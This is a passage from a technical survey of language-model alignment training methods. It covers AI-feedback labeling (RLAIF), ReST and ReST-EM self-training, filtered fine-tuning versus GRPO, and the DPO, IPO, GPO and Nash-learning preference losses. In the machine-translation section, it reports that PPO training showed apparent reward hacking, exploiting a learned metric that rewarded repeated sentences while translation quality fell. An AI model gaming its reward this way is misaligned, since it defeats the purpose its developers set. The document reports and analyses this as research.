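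In the main experiments the labeler was much larger than the policy, so the gains might have come from training a weak model on a strong model's labels. To test this, the team repeated the summarization experiment with PaLM 2 XS, a model the same size as the policy, as the labeler. Raters preferred the resulting policy to SFT 68% of the time, close to the 71% achieved with the large labeler (p = 0.07 for the difference). At equal length, the rate was 59% with either labeler. This is surprisingly good for a labeler that agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs and chose by position more than half the time. Lee and colleagues did not call it self-improvement, because the labeler was the general instruction-tuned model, the policy started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries, and other models had written the summaries in the pairs.

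Direct RLAIF leaves out the reward model. During reinforcement learning, a prompted model scores each new response from 1 to 10, and the rating is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model gives a 20% probability to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the rating is 7.1, which becomes 0.36 on the algorithm's scale from −1 to 1.

With a small labeler, direct RLAIF beat SFT on summaries 74% of the time, or 65% at equal length. It beat same-size RLAIF 60% of the time, or 56% at equal length. One plausible reason is that the labeler scores the policy's current responses, whereas a reward model learns from a fixed set of pairs that other models wrote. But the labeler must run throughout training, which takes more compute when it is larger than the reward model it replaces. Google DeepMind's later work on online AI feedback also queries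 a model during training, but has it compare responses rather than score them.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that annotators' ratings of two responses disagreed with their ranking of the same two for 60% of pairs, for both human and AI annotators. Because direct RLAIF uses scores instead of comparisons, it may optimize a slightly different preference from the standard method, even with the same labeler. The win rates suggest that the preference it optimized was at least as good for summaries.

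### The weak-teacher objection

The most serious challenge to RLAIF came from researchers at Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) pointed out that popular open models were trained on responses from GPT-3.5 during supervised fine-tuning, and then on preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model. The gain from the preference stage might then just make up for the weaker responses used in supervised fine-tuning.

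They tested this on about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, with base models from the Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek families. They trained the RLAIF models with supervised fine-tuning on 10% of the prompts, then with DPO on the rest, using response pairs labeled by GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. One response in each pair came from the teacher and the other from the fine-tuned model, because this worked better than two samples from the fine-tuned model. The comparison models had only supervised fine-tuning, on all the prompts. The final test used the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval. The judge was the same model that had labeled the training pairs, with the same prompt, which favors RLAIF.

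With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, RLAIF raised the win rate by more than 10 points for most base models. But supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses matched or beat RLAIF for every base model, as did fine-tuning on Claude's responses when Claude was the labeler. When the same strong model was both teacher and labeler, the preference stage added little or nothing.

Sharma and colleagues explained this with a simplified problem of 100 possible responses, in which the teacher's responses cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher immediately brings the student near the 80th percentile, while preference labels on the student's own samples can only favor the best of those samples, few of which are good. The base model also matters, since Llama 7B and Mistral 7B each reached nearly the same win rate whether they trained on preferences over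 their own responses or the other's. Llama's win rate was 45.0% with its own responses and 47.6% with Mistral's, and Mistral's was 71.1% with its own and 68.5% with Llama's.

This objection bears on the margins over SFT but does not undermine Google's central finding. The RLAIF and RLHF policies started from the same SFT model and differed in their labels, so a weak teacher would handicap both equally. Google's summarizer had learned by imitating summaries written by Reddit users, who were weak teachers, since raters preferred the RLAIF summaries to theirs 79% of the time. Google did not fine-tune PaLM 2 XS on summaries written by PaLM 2 L, so the experiments cannot show whether this simpler route would have done as well. It would probably have cost less. At the GPT-4 prices above, reading a post and writing one summary costs at most about 1.5 cents, roughly a quarter of the price of a label.

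The objection is less damaging to the Google experiments for two reasons. First, the same-size result shows a gain from a labeler no larger than the policy, so a gap in model size can't be the whole explanation, though a gap between PaLM 2's preferences and Reddit's writing still could be. Second, Google's reinforcement learning sampled new responses throughout training, while DPO learned from a fixed set. New samples can include good responses that the original pairs lacked, which loosens the limit in the 100-response example if the reward model scores those responses correctly.

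Sharma and colleagues limited their claim to AI feedback. They thought RLHF's gains over supervised fine-tuning were real, because RLHF starts from human demonstrations that are often mediocre. They advised developers to improve the supervised data before crediting AI feedback with an improvement.

### Biased labelers and narrow tests

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases that earlier work found in language models acting as judges: they prefer longer answers, the answer shown first, and answers from models like themselves.

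Google's averaging addresses the labeler's position bias but not any bias toward length. The length corrections in the results adjust for the human raters' preference for longer responses, not the labeler's, which Lee and colleagues did not measure. Some indirect evidence suggests that the labeler's preference was no stronger than people's. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters, RLHF summaries 161 and SFT summaries 132. If PaLM 2 had rewarded length much more than the human annotators did, the RLAIF summaries should have been noticeably longer than the RLHF summaries. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully on SFT after the team corrected for length.

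Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own outputs, could have had little effect in the standard set-up, because other models wrote the summaries that PaLM 2 compared. It could affect direct RLAIF, where a PaLM 2 model scores a PaLM 2 policy. Human raters did the final evaluation in both cases, so a labeler's bias could make the policy worse but could not inflate its win rate. Sharma and colleagues' tests used one model as both labeler and judge, so the same bias could inflate the win rate there.

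The objection that the experiments were narrow is harder to answer. They covered short summaries and two kinds of dialogue, with one small policy model and one family of labelers. They left out code, mathematics and long documents, where a labeler must check whether an answer is correct as well as whether it reads well. Google's researchers still used AI labels in later work, for instance to train the reward models in the 2024 WARM experiments.

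### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Later research has mostly looked for ways to make good use of a small number of human labels. Many systems still use some human supervision to check quality, according to Liu, Shi and Sun's survey. Google found no improvement from simply adding AI labels to human ones, and Xia and colleagues argue that mixing a few human labels into a large biased set does not generally remove the bias.

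Some groups try to improve the labeler before it labels. *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024) has the model answer the question first, then use its answer as a reference for criticizing the candidates. This made a 13-billion-parameter model a useful labeler. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, finds human-labeled pairs similar to the pair being judged and shows them to several models as examples, then merges their judgements so that no single model's bias dominates. It also randomizes the order of the responses. This needs only one call per judgement, but it turns position bias into noise, whereas Google's averaging over both orders cancels most of the bias.

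*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sends people only the labels that are probably wrong. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the result. The system then computes how much higher the reward model scores the response that each label favors. It keeps labels with a large positive gap, which fit the general pattern, and reverses those with a large negative gap, which contradict it. People label the pairs in between, starting with the most doubtful, and the cycle repeats with a new reward model. On TL;DR and Anthropic's dialogue data, this matched the accuracy of full human labeling with 6% to 7% of the human work.

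The method finds labels that are inconsistent with the rest, so it would miss a consistent bias, such as always favoring the longer answer. The reward model would learn that bias and agree with the biased labels. The only safeguard is that people check a small sample, under 0.1% of the data, from the region where the reward model and the labels agree.

Xia and colleagues address consistent bias directly. Their debiased version of DPO trains on the AI labels and then uses the human-labeled pairs to estimate how far those labels distort the loss. With ℓ for the DPO loss on one pair, the corrected objective is

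average of ℓ(AI label) over AI-labeled pairs − average of w · [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over human-labeled pairs.

The weight w adjusts for differences in how the two sets of responses were generated. If the AI and human labels always match, the second term vanishes and only the AI labels affect the loss. If the AI labeler favors long answers, the mismatches on the human-labeled pairs counteract that bias. The error bound contains a term proportional to √(ν/n), where n is the number of human labels and ν is the rate at which the AI disagrees with people, so an AI labeler that agrees with people more often reduces the number of human labels needed.

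In a test on positive movie reviews, the corrected method beat the SFT model 93.30% of the time, as scored by a sentiment classifier. Ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 83.92% of the time, and DPO on entirely correct labels won 96.14%. But the researchers made their "AI" labels by reversing 40% of the correct ones at random, then restored the correct label on a fifth of the pairs. The experiment therefore shows that the correction recovers from random noise, but only the theory covers real labeler bias, such as a systematic preference for length or position. In *DeDPO* (2026), a similar correction for image generators used labels from actual synthetic annotators and matched or beat training on fully human-labeled data.

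The choice of loss also affects how much label noise a policy can tolerate. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to extend a few human labels to a large dataset. The comparison model was trained on 50,000 original labels, about a hundred times as many as the probe used. In a small human evaluation on Anthropic's dialogue data, policies trained on the probe's labels beat that model with IPO, a Google DeepMind loss for training directly on preference pairs. With DPO they lost to it but still beat a policy trained on random labels.

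## ReST: training a model on its own filtered samples

Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) replaces the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF with repeated fine-tuning. The policy generates many responses, a reward model scores them, and the policy trains on the high-scoring responses with the ordinary imitation loss. Google DeepMind researchers published ReST in August 2023. In December another Google DeepMind group published ReST-EM, which keeps the loop but checks whether each answer is correct instead of scoring it with a reward model.

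Online training takes more compute as models grow, and offline training is limited by its fixed dataset. ReST draws samples in large batches and reuses each batch several times.

### Grow and Improve

The procedure, which Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, tested on machine translation, has an outer loop (Grow) and an inner loop (Improve):

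1. Train an initial policy on human examples.
2. Grow: sample many responses to each training prompt from the current policy, add them to the human examples, and score everything with the reward model.
3. Improve: drop every example that scores at or below a threshold τ, and fine-tune the policy on the rest until its reward on held-out prompts stops rising.
4. Raise τ and repeat step 3, starting from the policy just trained.
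5. After the last threshold, return to step 2 with the new policy.

The loss on one example is −F(x, y; τ) · log π(y|x), where F is 1 if the reward exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The first threshold is above the average reward of the current samples, so a policy that imitates the samples that pass the filter well should get a higher average reward than the policy that generated them.

Suppose the policy writes five translations each of an easy sentence and a hard one.

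| Threshold | Kept, easy sentence | Kept, hard sentence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55, 0.68, 0.82, 0.91, 0.96 | 0.31, 0.44, 0.58, 0.66, 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.82, 0.91, 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.82, 0.91, 0.96 | none | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.91, 0.96 | none | 0.94 |

Raising the threshold improves the data but leaves fewer samples. At 0.8 and above, the hard sentence contributes none. Language models quickly overfit small datasets, so each Improve step uses a lower learning rate than the last. Gulcehre and colleagues also tried keeping a top percentage of each sentence's translations, with results similar to those from a single threshold. In this example, keeping the top fifth would select the translations that scored 0.96 and 0.74.

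### Machine translation results

Translation suited the experiment because it already had well-tested reward models. The team used Metric X, a learned model that scores a translation from the source sentence without a human reference. The policies were fairly small translation models. The three datasets were IWSLT 2014 (German to English), WMT 2020 (Chinese to English) and Web Domain, an internal Google set (English to Chinese). Each Grow step sampled between 25 and 1,000 translations per sentence.

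Every Improve step raised the average reward on all three datasets. The table gives the IWSLT results on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| PPO | 71.6 |

Almost all the gain from the first Grow step came from filtering, since training on the unfiltered samples added only one point. A second Grow step helped much less on Web Domain, where it added 0.8 points. Plain imitation of the filtered samples, the simplest loss, led to higher reward than the offline reinforcement learning losses the team tried.

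PPO drew 24 million samples, compared with 16 million for ReST with one Grow step, but barely improved the reward. Its BLEU score, a measure of word overlap with reference translations, fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's did not change. Gulcehre and colleagues took this as a sign of reward hacking. But the small reward gain may also mean that the PPO baseline was weak, so the result is better evidence that ReST works than that it beats well-tuned online training.

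Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6 and preferred every ReST variant to the SFT policy, but their ranking of the variants did not match the reward model's. A single Grow step was best by human scores, even though a second raised the reward further, so the 83.1 in the table probably overstates the gain in quality. Metric X sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the team repeated the sentence. Its scores for poor translations also varied widely, perhaps because its training data contained mostly good ones. Gulcehre and colleagues suggested retraining the reward model on new human labels between Grow steps but left this for later work.

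### ReST-EM and its derivation

For math problems with known answers and programs that can be run against tests, a simple check can replace the reward model. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) showed that the resulting loop is a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical method that alternates between estimating something unobserved and refitting a model to the estimate.

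Let r(x, y) be 1 if response y solves problem x and 0 otherwise. The policy's chance of solving x is the sum of π(y|x) · r(x, y) over all responses. Nobody can add up every possible response, but for any distribution q over responses, Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound:

log Σ π(y|x) r(x, y) ≥ E_q[log r(x, y)] − KL(q ‖ π).

EM raises the right-hand side in two alternating steps.

- **E-step.** Hold π fixed and choose the best q. The solution is q(y|x) ∝ r(x, y) · π(y|x), which is the current policy with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. Sampling from the policy and discarding wrong answers draws from exactly this distribution.
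- **M-step.** Hold q fixed and choose the π that minimizes KL(q ‖ π). This is the same as maximizing E_q[log π(y|x)], or supervised fine-tuning on the samples that passed. Fine-tuning on best-of-N samples minimizes a KL divergence in this same "forward" direction.

For example, suppose the policy writes one correct solution 15% of the time, another 5% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The E-step assigns the two correct solutions probabilities of 75% and 25%. The KL divergence from π is then log 5, so the bound equals log 0.2, the exact log-probability of solving the problem. A perfect M-step would copy q and solve the problem every time. In practice the improvement is partial, because the policy learns from a limited number of samples and one set of parameters must serve every problem. EM's guarantee covers only the training objective, not performance on new problems. The 3-to-1 ratio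 between the two correct solutions stays the same, so the method cannot favor sound reasoning over flawed reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

ReST's threshold fits the same derivation if r is 1 when the reward exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. Each Improve step is then an M-step with a stricter r. With a correct-or-incorrect check, every threshold between 0 and 1 selects the same samples, so ReST-EM needs only one Improve step per round. It also leaves out the human solutions and fine-tunes the original pre-trained model in every round, whereas ReST continues from the latest policy. In a coding experiment, the two approaches to fine-tuning did about equally well on the training benchmark, but starting from the pre-trained model each round did much better on HumanEval, a separate coding test.

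### PaLM 2 on mathematics and code

Singh and colleagues trained PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. They sampled 32 solutions from the model for each MATH problem and 64 for each APPS problem, then trained on at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate.

On MATH, test accuracy rose by 5.94 points for PaLM 2-S and 6.34 for PaLM 2-L. On APPS, it rose by 5.6 points for a small coding version of PaLM 2 and 6.4 for PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% on MATH after three rounds. One round with three times as many solutions reached 40.3%, so new samples from an improved policy helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one.

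Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions worked much better than fine-tuning on human ones, partly because the model supplied several solutions per problem and people usually supplied one. To remove this advantage, Singh and colleagues trained on a single solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and the model's solutions still gave better results. They suggested that model-written text is closer to what the policy would produce anyway, which fits the earlier SLiC-HF and RSO results on training with a policy's own samples. PaLM 2-S also learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from human ones, so the benefit carried over between models.

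The number of useful rounds depended on the dataset. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but most of the test gain on MATH came in the first round, and test accuracy on APPS fell in the second. Singh and colleagues suspected overfitting, which would be more likely on APPS because it has about a third as many problems as MATH.

In tests on other tasks, the training did little damage. Training on MATH also improved results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 varied tasks, no score fell much. The team also graded PaLM 2-L's answers to the 2023 Hungarian high school mathematics final, and it outscored every other model compared except GPT-4.

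### STaR and RAFT

Self-training on checked answers predates both Google papers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, write out its reasoning for each question, then fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

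The loop stalls once the model can't solve any new training problems, because it learns nothing from failures. STaR addresses this with rationalization, in which the model sees the correct answer, writes reasoning that leads to it, and then trains on that reasoning without the hint. When Singh and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments, it produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning, so they relied on drawing more samples.

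*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, April 2023) applies the idea to human preferences by repeatedly fine-tuning a policy on its own best-of-N samples. It uses only the ranking of the rewards, so their scale doesn't matter. But it keeps one response for every prompt, even when all the responses are poor, whereas a threshold would drop that prompt. Like ReST, RAFT separates sampling from training, so it needs only one model in memory at a time.

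| Method | Samples per prompt | What it trains on | Starting model in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One, plus a retry with the answer as a hint | Correct solutions | Original pre-trained model |
| RAFT | Several | The highest-scoring response | Latest policy |
| ReST | 25 to 1,000 | Responses and human examples above a threshold | Latest policy |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | Up to ten correct solutions | Original pre-trained model |

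### What the discarded samples could teach

All four methods give rejected samples zero weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the online algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also uses low-scoring samples. It samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the wrong answers less probable. Filtering would train only on the two correct answers. If all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt under either method.

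Training on wrong answers can also correct bad habits that a model learns from right ones. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, a collaboration between Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Adding the model's own correct solutions worked as well as doubling this synthetic data. But continuing to add correct solutions to the same problems could do harm, because some reached the right answer through irrelevant or wrong steps, which the model learned to repeat.

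Adding wrong solutions helped as much as using eight times the data, but only when the training pairs isolated the step where a solution went wrong. Standard DPO on pairs of whole correct and incorrect solutions gave little further improvement as the data grew. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step caused it, so finding that step takes extra sampling from partial solutions.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a model on its own correct answers makes its answers less varied. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), this training raised the chance that a single attempt succeeds but reduced variety, which lowered the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Training only by penalizing wrong answers improved both. Earlier, ReST-EM had raised PaLM 2-L's success rate for every number of attempts tested, perhaps because it ran only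 a few rounds and restarted from the original model each time.

How well penalties work also depends on what the model already knows. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that penalties alone worked on tasks that already suited the model, but that training only on correct answers did better on logic tasks where the model was weak. Suppressing one wrong answer helps little if most of the alternatives are also wrong.

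### Filtering alongside online reinforcement learning

Since DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, online reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, often with GRPO, has become the standard way to train models to reason. Researchers disagree about how much it improves on training with filtered samples.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found small differences in accuracy between RAFT, PPO and GRPO. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on about 860,000 problems, drawing new samples from the current policy at every iteration. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 23.6% to 52.3% with RAFT, 52.5% with PPO and 56.3% with GRPO. Adding PPO's correction for reused samples and its limit on large policy changes raised RAFT's accuracy to 56.1%. Both versions of RAFT learned quickly at first, but their outputs soon became less varied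 and GRPO overtook them.

The gap was larger when the filtered samples came from an old policy. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on at most 100 counting problems. With 73 problems, one round of filtered fine-tuning scored 66.9% on the test, about the same as the untrained model's 67.3%. Three ReST-style rounds scored 70.1%, and GRPO scored 77.8%. GRPO renewed its samples 300 times and also drew more of them, but it still beat single-round filtering by 8 to 9 points when both used the same number of samples.

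The experiment used a single synthetic task and did not cap the number of solutions per problem in the filtered data. Only 595 of the 7,961 samples in the mixed-difficulty set came from hard problems, an imbalance that ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem was meant to reduce. The experiment therefore probably understates what ReST-EM could do. Together with the RAFT results, it suggests that frequent new samples account for part of online training's advantage.

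Some newer methods use filtering to choose where online training should start. *ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) samples programs from the current policy and drops problems on which all the programs earn similar rewards. For the remaining problems, it cuts the best program off partway, usually near the beginning, and uses GRPO to train the model to complete it. The model never imitates the original ending, so it can still find a better one.

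After two rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method averaged 0.655 on six coding benchmarks, compared with 0.590 for GRPO and 0.526 for a version of ReST-EM that trains with DPO. The model scored 0.503 before this training. In a separate run on Llama 3 8B, the method took 1,752 GPU-hours, including the initial sampling, while GRPO took 2,080 for the same number of training steps.

Other work improves the samples before filtering. Gulcehre and colleagues had suggested using tree search in the Grow step, and *ReST-MCTS* (2024) combined tree search with a model that scores partial solutions. *Re-ReST* (2024) adds a reflector model that helps produce better samples for training agents. Re-ReST needs reliable feedback on whether a task succeeded, so it would be harder to apply to open-ended conversation.

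Developers also use filtered fine-tuning between stages of reinforcement learning. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for physical tasks, a policy from the first reinforcement learning stage generates four solutions to each question. The developers use a language model to reject poor reasoning and favor questions whose four answers agree. They then train a clean pre-trained checkpoint on the remaining solutions, much as ReST-EM does in each round, and start the second stage from the resulting model.

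## IPO, GPO and Nash learning: direct preference losses and their theory

ReST needs a score for every sample it filters, whereas DPO and the direct variant of SLiC-HF train on preference pairs alone. Soon after DPO appeared, a group at Google DeepMind began to study what such losses optimize. Its work led to a loss with a finite target (IPO), a general recipe for preference losses (GPO), a method that treats training as a game between policies (Nash learning), and a method for responses that people rate one at a time (DRO).

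### DPO's loss and its saturation problem

DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ(β h), where h = log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)).

The margin h measures how far training has shifted the policy from the reference policy π₀ toward the preferred response and away from the rejected one. The constant β is the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF. In the loss, βh replaces the Bradley–Terry reward gap because the prompt-dependent term in DPO's reward formula cancels within a pair.

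Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, examined what happens when one response always wins. The Bradley–Terry model gives a 100% win probability only if the reward gap is infinite. The best policy depends on that gap divided by β, the weight on the KL penalty, and the result is infinite for any β. DPO therefore keeps raising the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's, and the KL penalty no longer affects where training ends.

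Unanimous data are common because most preference pairs carry a single label. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B. Three labels will all favor A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and with one label, the preference always looks certain. DPO also pushes the probability of a response toward zero if the response appears only once and loses.

RLHF relies on the same Bradley–Terry model as DPO but is less prone to overfitting. Azar and colleagues argue that its reward model usually underfits the preference labels, which keeps the reward gaps between responses finite. DPO has no separate reward model and so lacks this protection, although stopping training early helps.

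### IPO: a loss with a finite target

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of beating a response from the dataset, minus the KL penalty. Raising a win probability from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41, and a certain win has infinite log-odds. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the log-odds with the win probability itself, which can't exceed 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with this win probability as the reward.

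Reinforcement learning could optimize that objective, but Azar and colleagues turned it into a loss on pairs of responses. Let g(y) denote the probability that y beats a response drawn from the distribution that generated the data.

1. Under the KL penalty, the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) · e^(g(y)/β).
2. For any two responses, the log-ratio cancels the rescaling constant and leaves h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/β.
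3. A policy that satisfies this equation for every pair also minimizes the average squared difference between its two sides. Nobody knows g, but the average loss changes only by a constant if a recorded label, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, replaces g(y) − g(y′). This requires that both responses come independently from the same source.
4. Each pair counts in both orders, once with a target of 1/β and once with a target of 0. The average of the two squared errors is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant.

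The IPO loss on a pair is therefore

loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A always beats B, and the reference policy produces each half the time. The table shows the policy at the end of training.

| β | IPO's final margin | A's probability relative to B's | Probability of A, IPO | Probability of A, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.05 times | 51% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 62% | 100% |
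| 0.5 | 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 100% |

IPO also learns a weaker preference than DPO when people disagree. If people prefer response A 80% of the time, most labels pull IPO's margin toward 1/(2β) and the rest toward −1/(2β), so it settles at 0.3/β, compared with 1.39/β for DPO. With β = 1, IPO produces A 57% of the time and DPO 80%, so comparing the two methods at the same β would be misleading.

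Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with three or four possible responses and no language model. In one, the data contained a single comparison of each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO converged on A at every β tested, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when β was large.

A finite margin does not guarantee that the policy stays close to its reference. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out, IPO and DPO control only the ratio between two responses. If training makes both a thousand times less probable, h stays the same, and the lost probability moves to responses outside the dataset. Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a unique solution assumes that the data can include every response the reference policy can give, which no practical text dataset comes close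 to doing.

### GPO: a family of losses

Statisticians fit classifiers with many losses, including the logistic loss in DPO and the hinge loss in SLiC. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, February 2024) showed that any convex function f that slopes downward at zero gives a preference loss f(βh). DPO, IPO and the normalized form of SLiC are special cases.

The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin wider at the start of training (βh = 0) and after the margin has grown to βh = 3. A negative number means training narrows the margin.

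| Loss | f(z), with z = βh | Push at z = 0 | Push at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | max(0, 1 − z)² | 2 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | 2 | −4 |

The squared loss here is the IPO loss with β doubled. Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss as convex, but it can't be, because it is bounded.

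The shape of f at wide margins determines how closely a given β keeps the policy to its reference. The exponential and Savage losses, like DPO's, keep widening the margin, but with a gradient that shrinks toward zero. The truncated quadratic and hinge losses have zero gradient once the margin is wide enough, and the squared loss narrows a margin that has grown too wide.

Near the start of training, the smooth losses resemble one another. For small h,

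f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) β h + ½ f″(0) β² h².

The term in h pushes the policy toward the preferred response, and the term in h² keeps it close to the reference policy. At the start of training, each loss therefore behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This factor is ½ for DPO, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same initial regularization.

The h² term is an imperfect substitute for the KL penalty. Tang and colleagues showed that the KL gradient comes from a similar squared penalty on responses sampled from the current policy, whereas an offline loss applies the penalty to responses in the dataset. On TL;DR summaries, the KL and the offline penalty rose together when β was large, with the KL about ten times higher. When β was small, this relationship no longer held, and the policy could drift in ways that barely changed the offline penalty.

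To compare the losses, the team used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the ground truth, much as Gao and colleagues had done for RLHF. They trained with each loss at a range of β values. As KL grew, win rates rose and then fell along nearly the same curve for every loss. The squared losses did best at a β of about 1, and most others did best nearer 10. When PaLM 2 judged 2,000 summaries, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

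IPO's advantage in the toy problems therefore did not carry over to summarization. Six of IPO's seven authors also worked on GPO, so poor tuning of IPO is unlikely to explain the finding. Tang and colleagues note that real preferences are almost never unanimous. A language model also shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs probably limit DPO's margins even when each pair has one label.

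### When preferences form a cycle

IPO avoids the Bradley–Terry model but still rates each response against a fixed set of opponents. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, let the opponent change as well. One reason is that preferences can be cyclic. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three responses as follows:

- Group 1: A, then B, then C
- Group 2: B, then C, then A
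- Group 3: C, then A, then B

Even if each person's preferences are consistent, two-thirds of people can prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No scores can reproduce this pattern, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for each pair.

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads two responses together and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

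π* = arg max over π of [min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)],

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to one from π′. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. A policy that always answers A would lose to one that always answers C two-thirds of the time.

The equilibrium also changes smoothly as the population changes. If Group 1 grows to 34% and the others shrink to 33%, A gets the highest score, and a policy that only maximizes reward always answers A, although 66% of people prefer C to A. If the extra percentage point goes to Group 3 instead, that policy switches entirely to C, while the equilibrium moves only from 34% A, 32% B and 34% C to 32% A, 34% B and 34% C. A KL penalty would soften the switch in RLHF, because the score gaps are tiny.

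Reward and win probability can favor different policies even when preferences contain no cycles. Munos and colleagues give another example, with three responses that fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2. They allow only policies that give the first response twice as often as the second. Among these, mixing the first two responses earns the highest average reward, 0.73. Always giving the third response earns 0.69 but wins 50.5% of comparisons against that mixture.

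The team did not measure how often cycles occur in real preference data, but the preference model predicted human choices slightly better than a reward model of the same size, with a peak accuracy of about 78% against 76%. The SLiC-HF team had found a similar gap.

### The Nash-MD update

Nash-MD (for "mirror descent") finds the equilibrium of a game in which both players also pay a KL penalty. Each step has two parts, with η as the step size:

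1. Mix the current policy with the reference: q(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ηβ) · π₀(y)^(ηβ).
2. Raise the probability of responses that beat the mixture: π_new(y) ∝ q(y) · e^(η P(y ≻ q)).

In the cycle, suppose the reference policy is uniform and the current policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With η = 1 and β = 0.1, the mixture is 57% A and 21% each for B and C. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 44% and C 56%. The new policy gives A 57% of the time, B 20% and C 23%. C gains the most because it beats A, the current favorite.

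Munos and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy, whereas many algorithms for such games guarantee only that the average of all past policies converges. Storing all those policies would be impractical for a language model.

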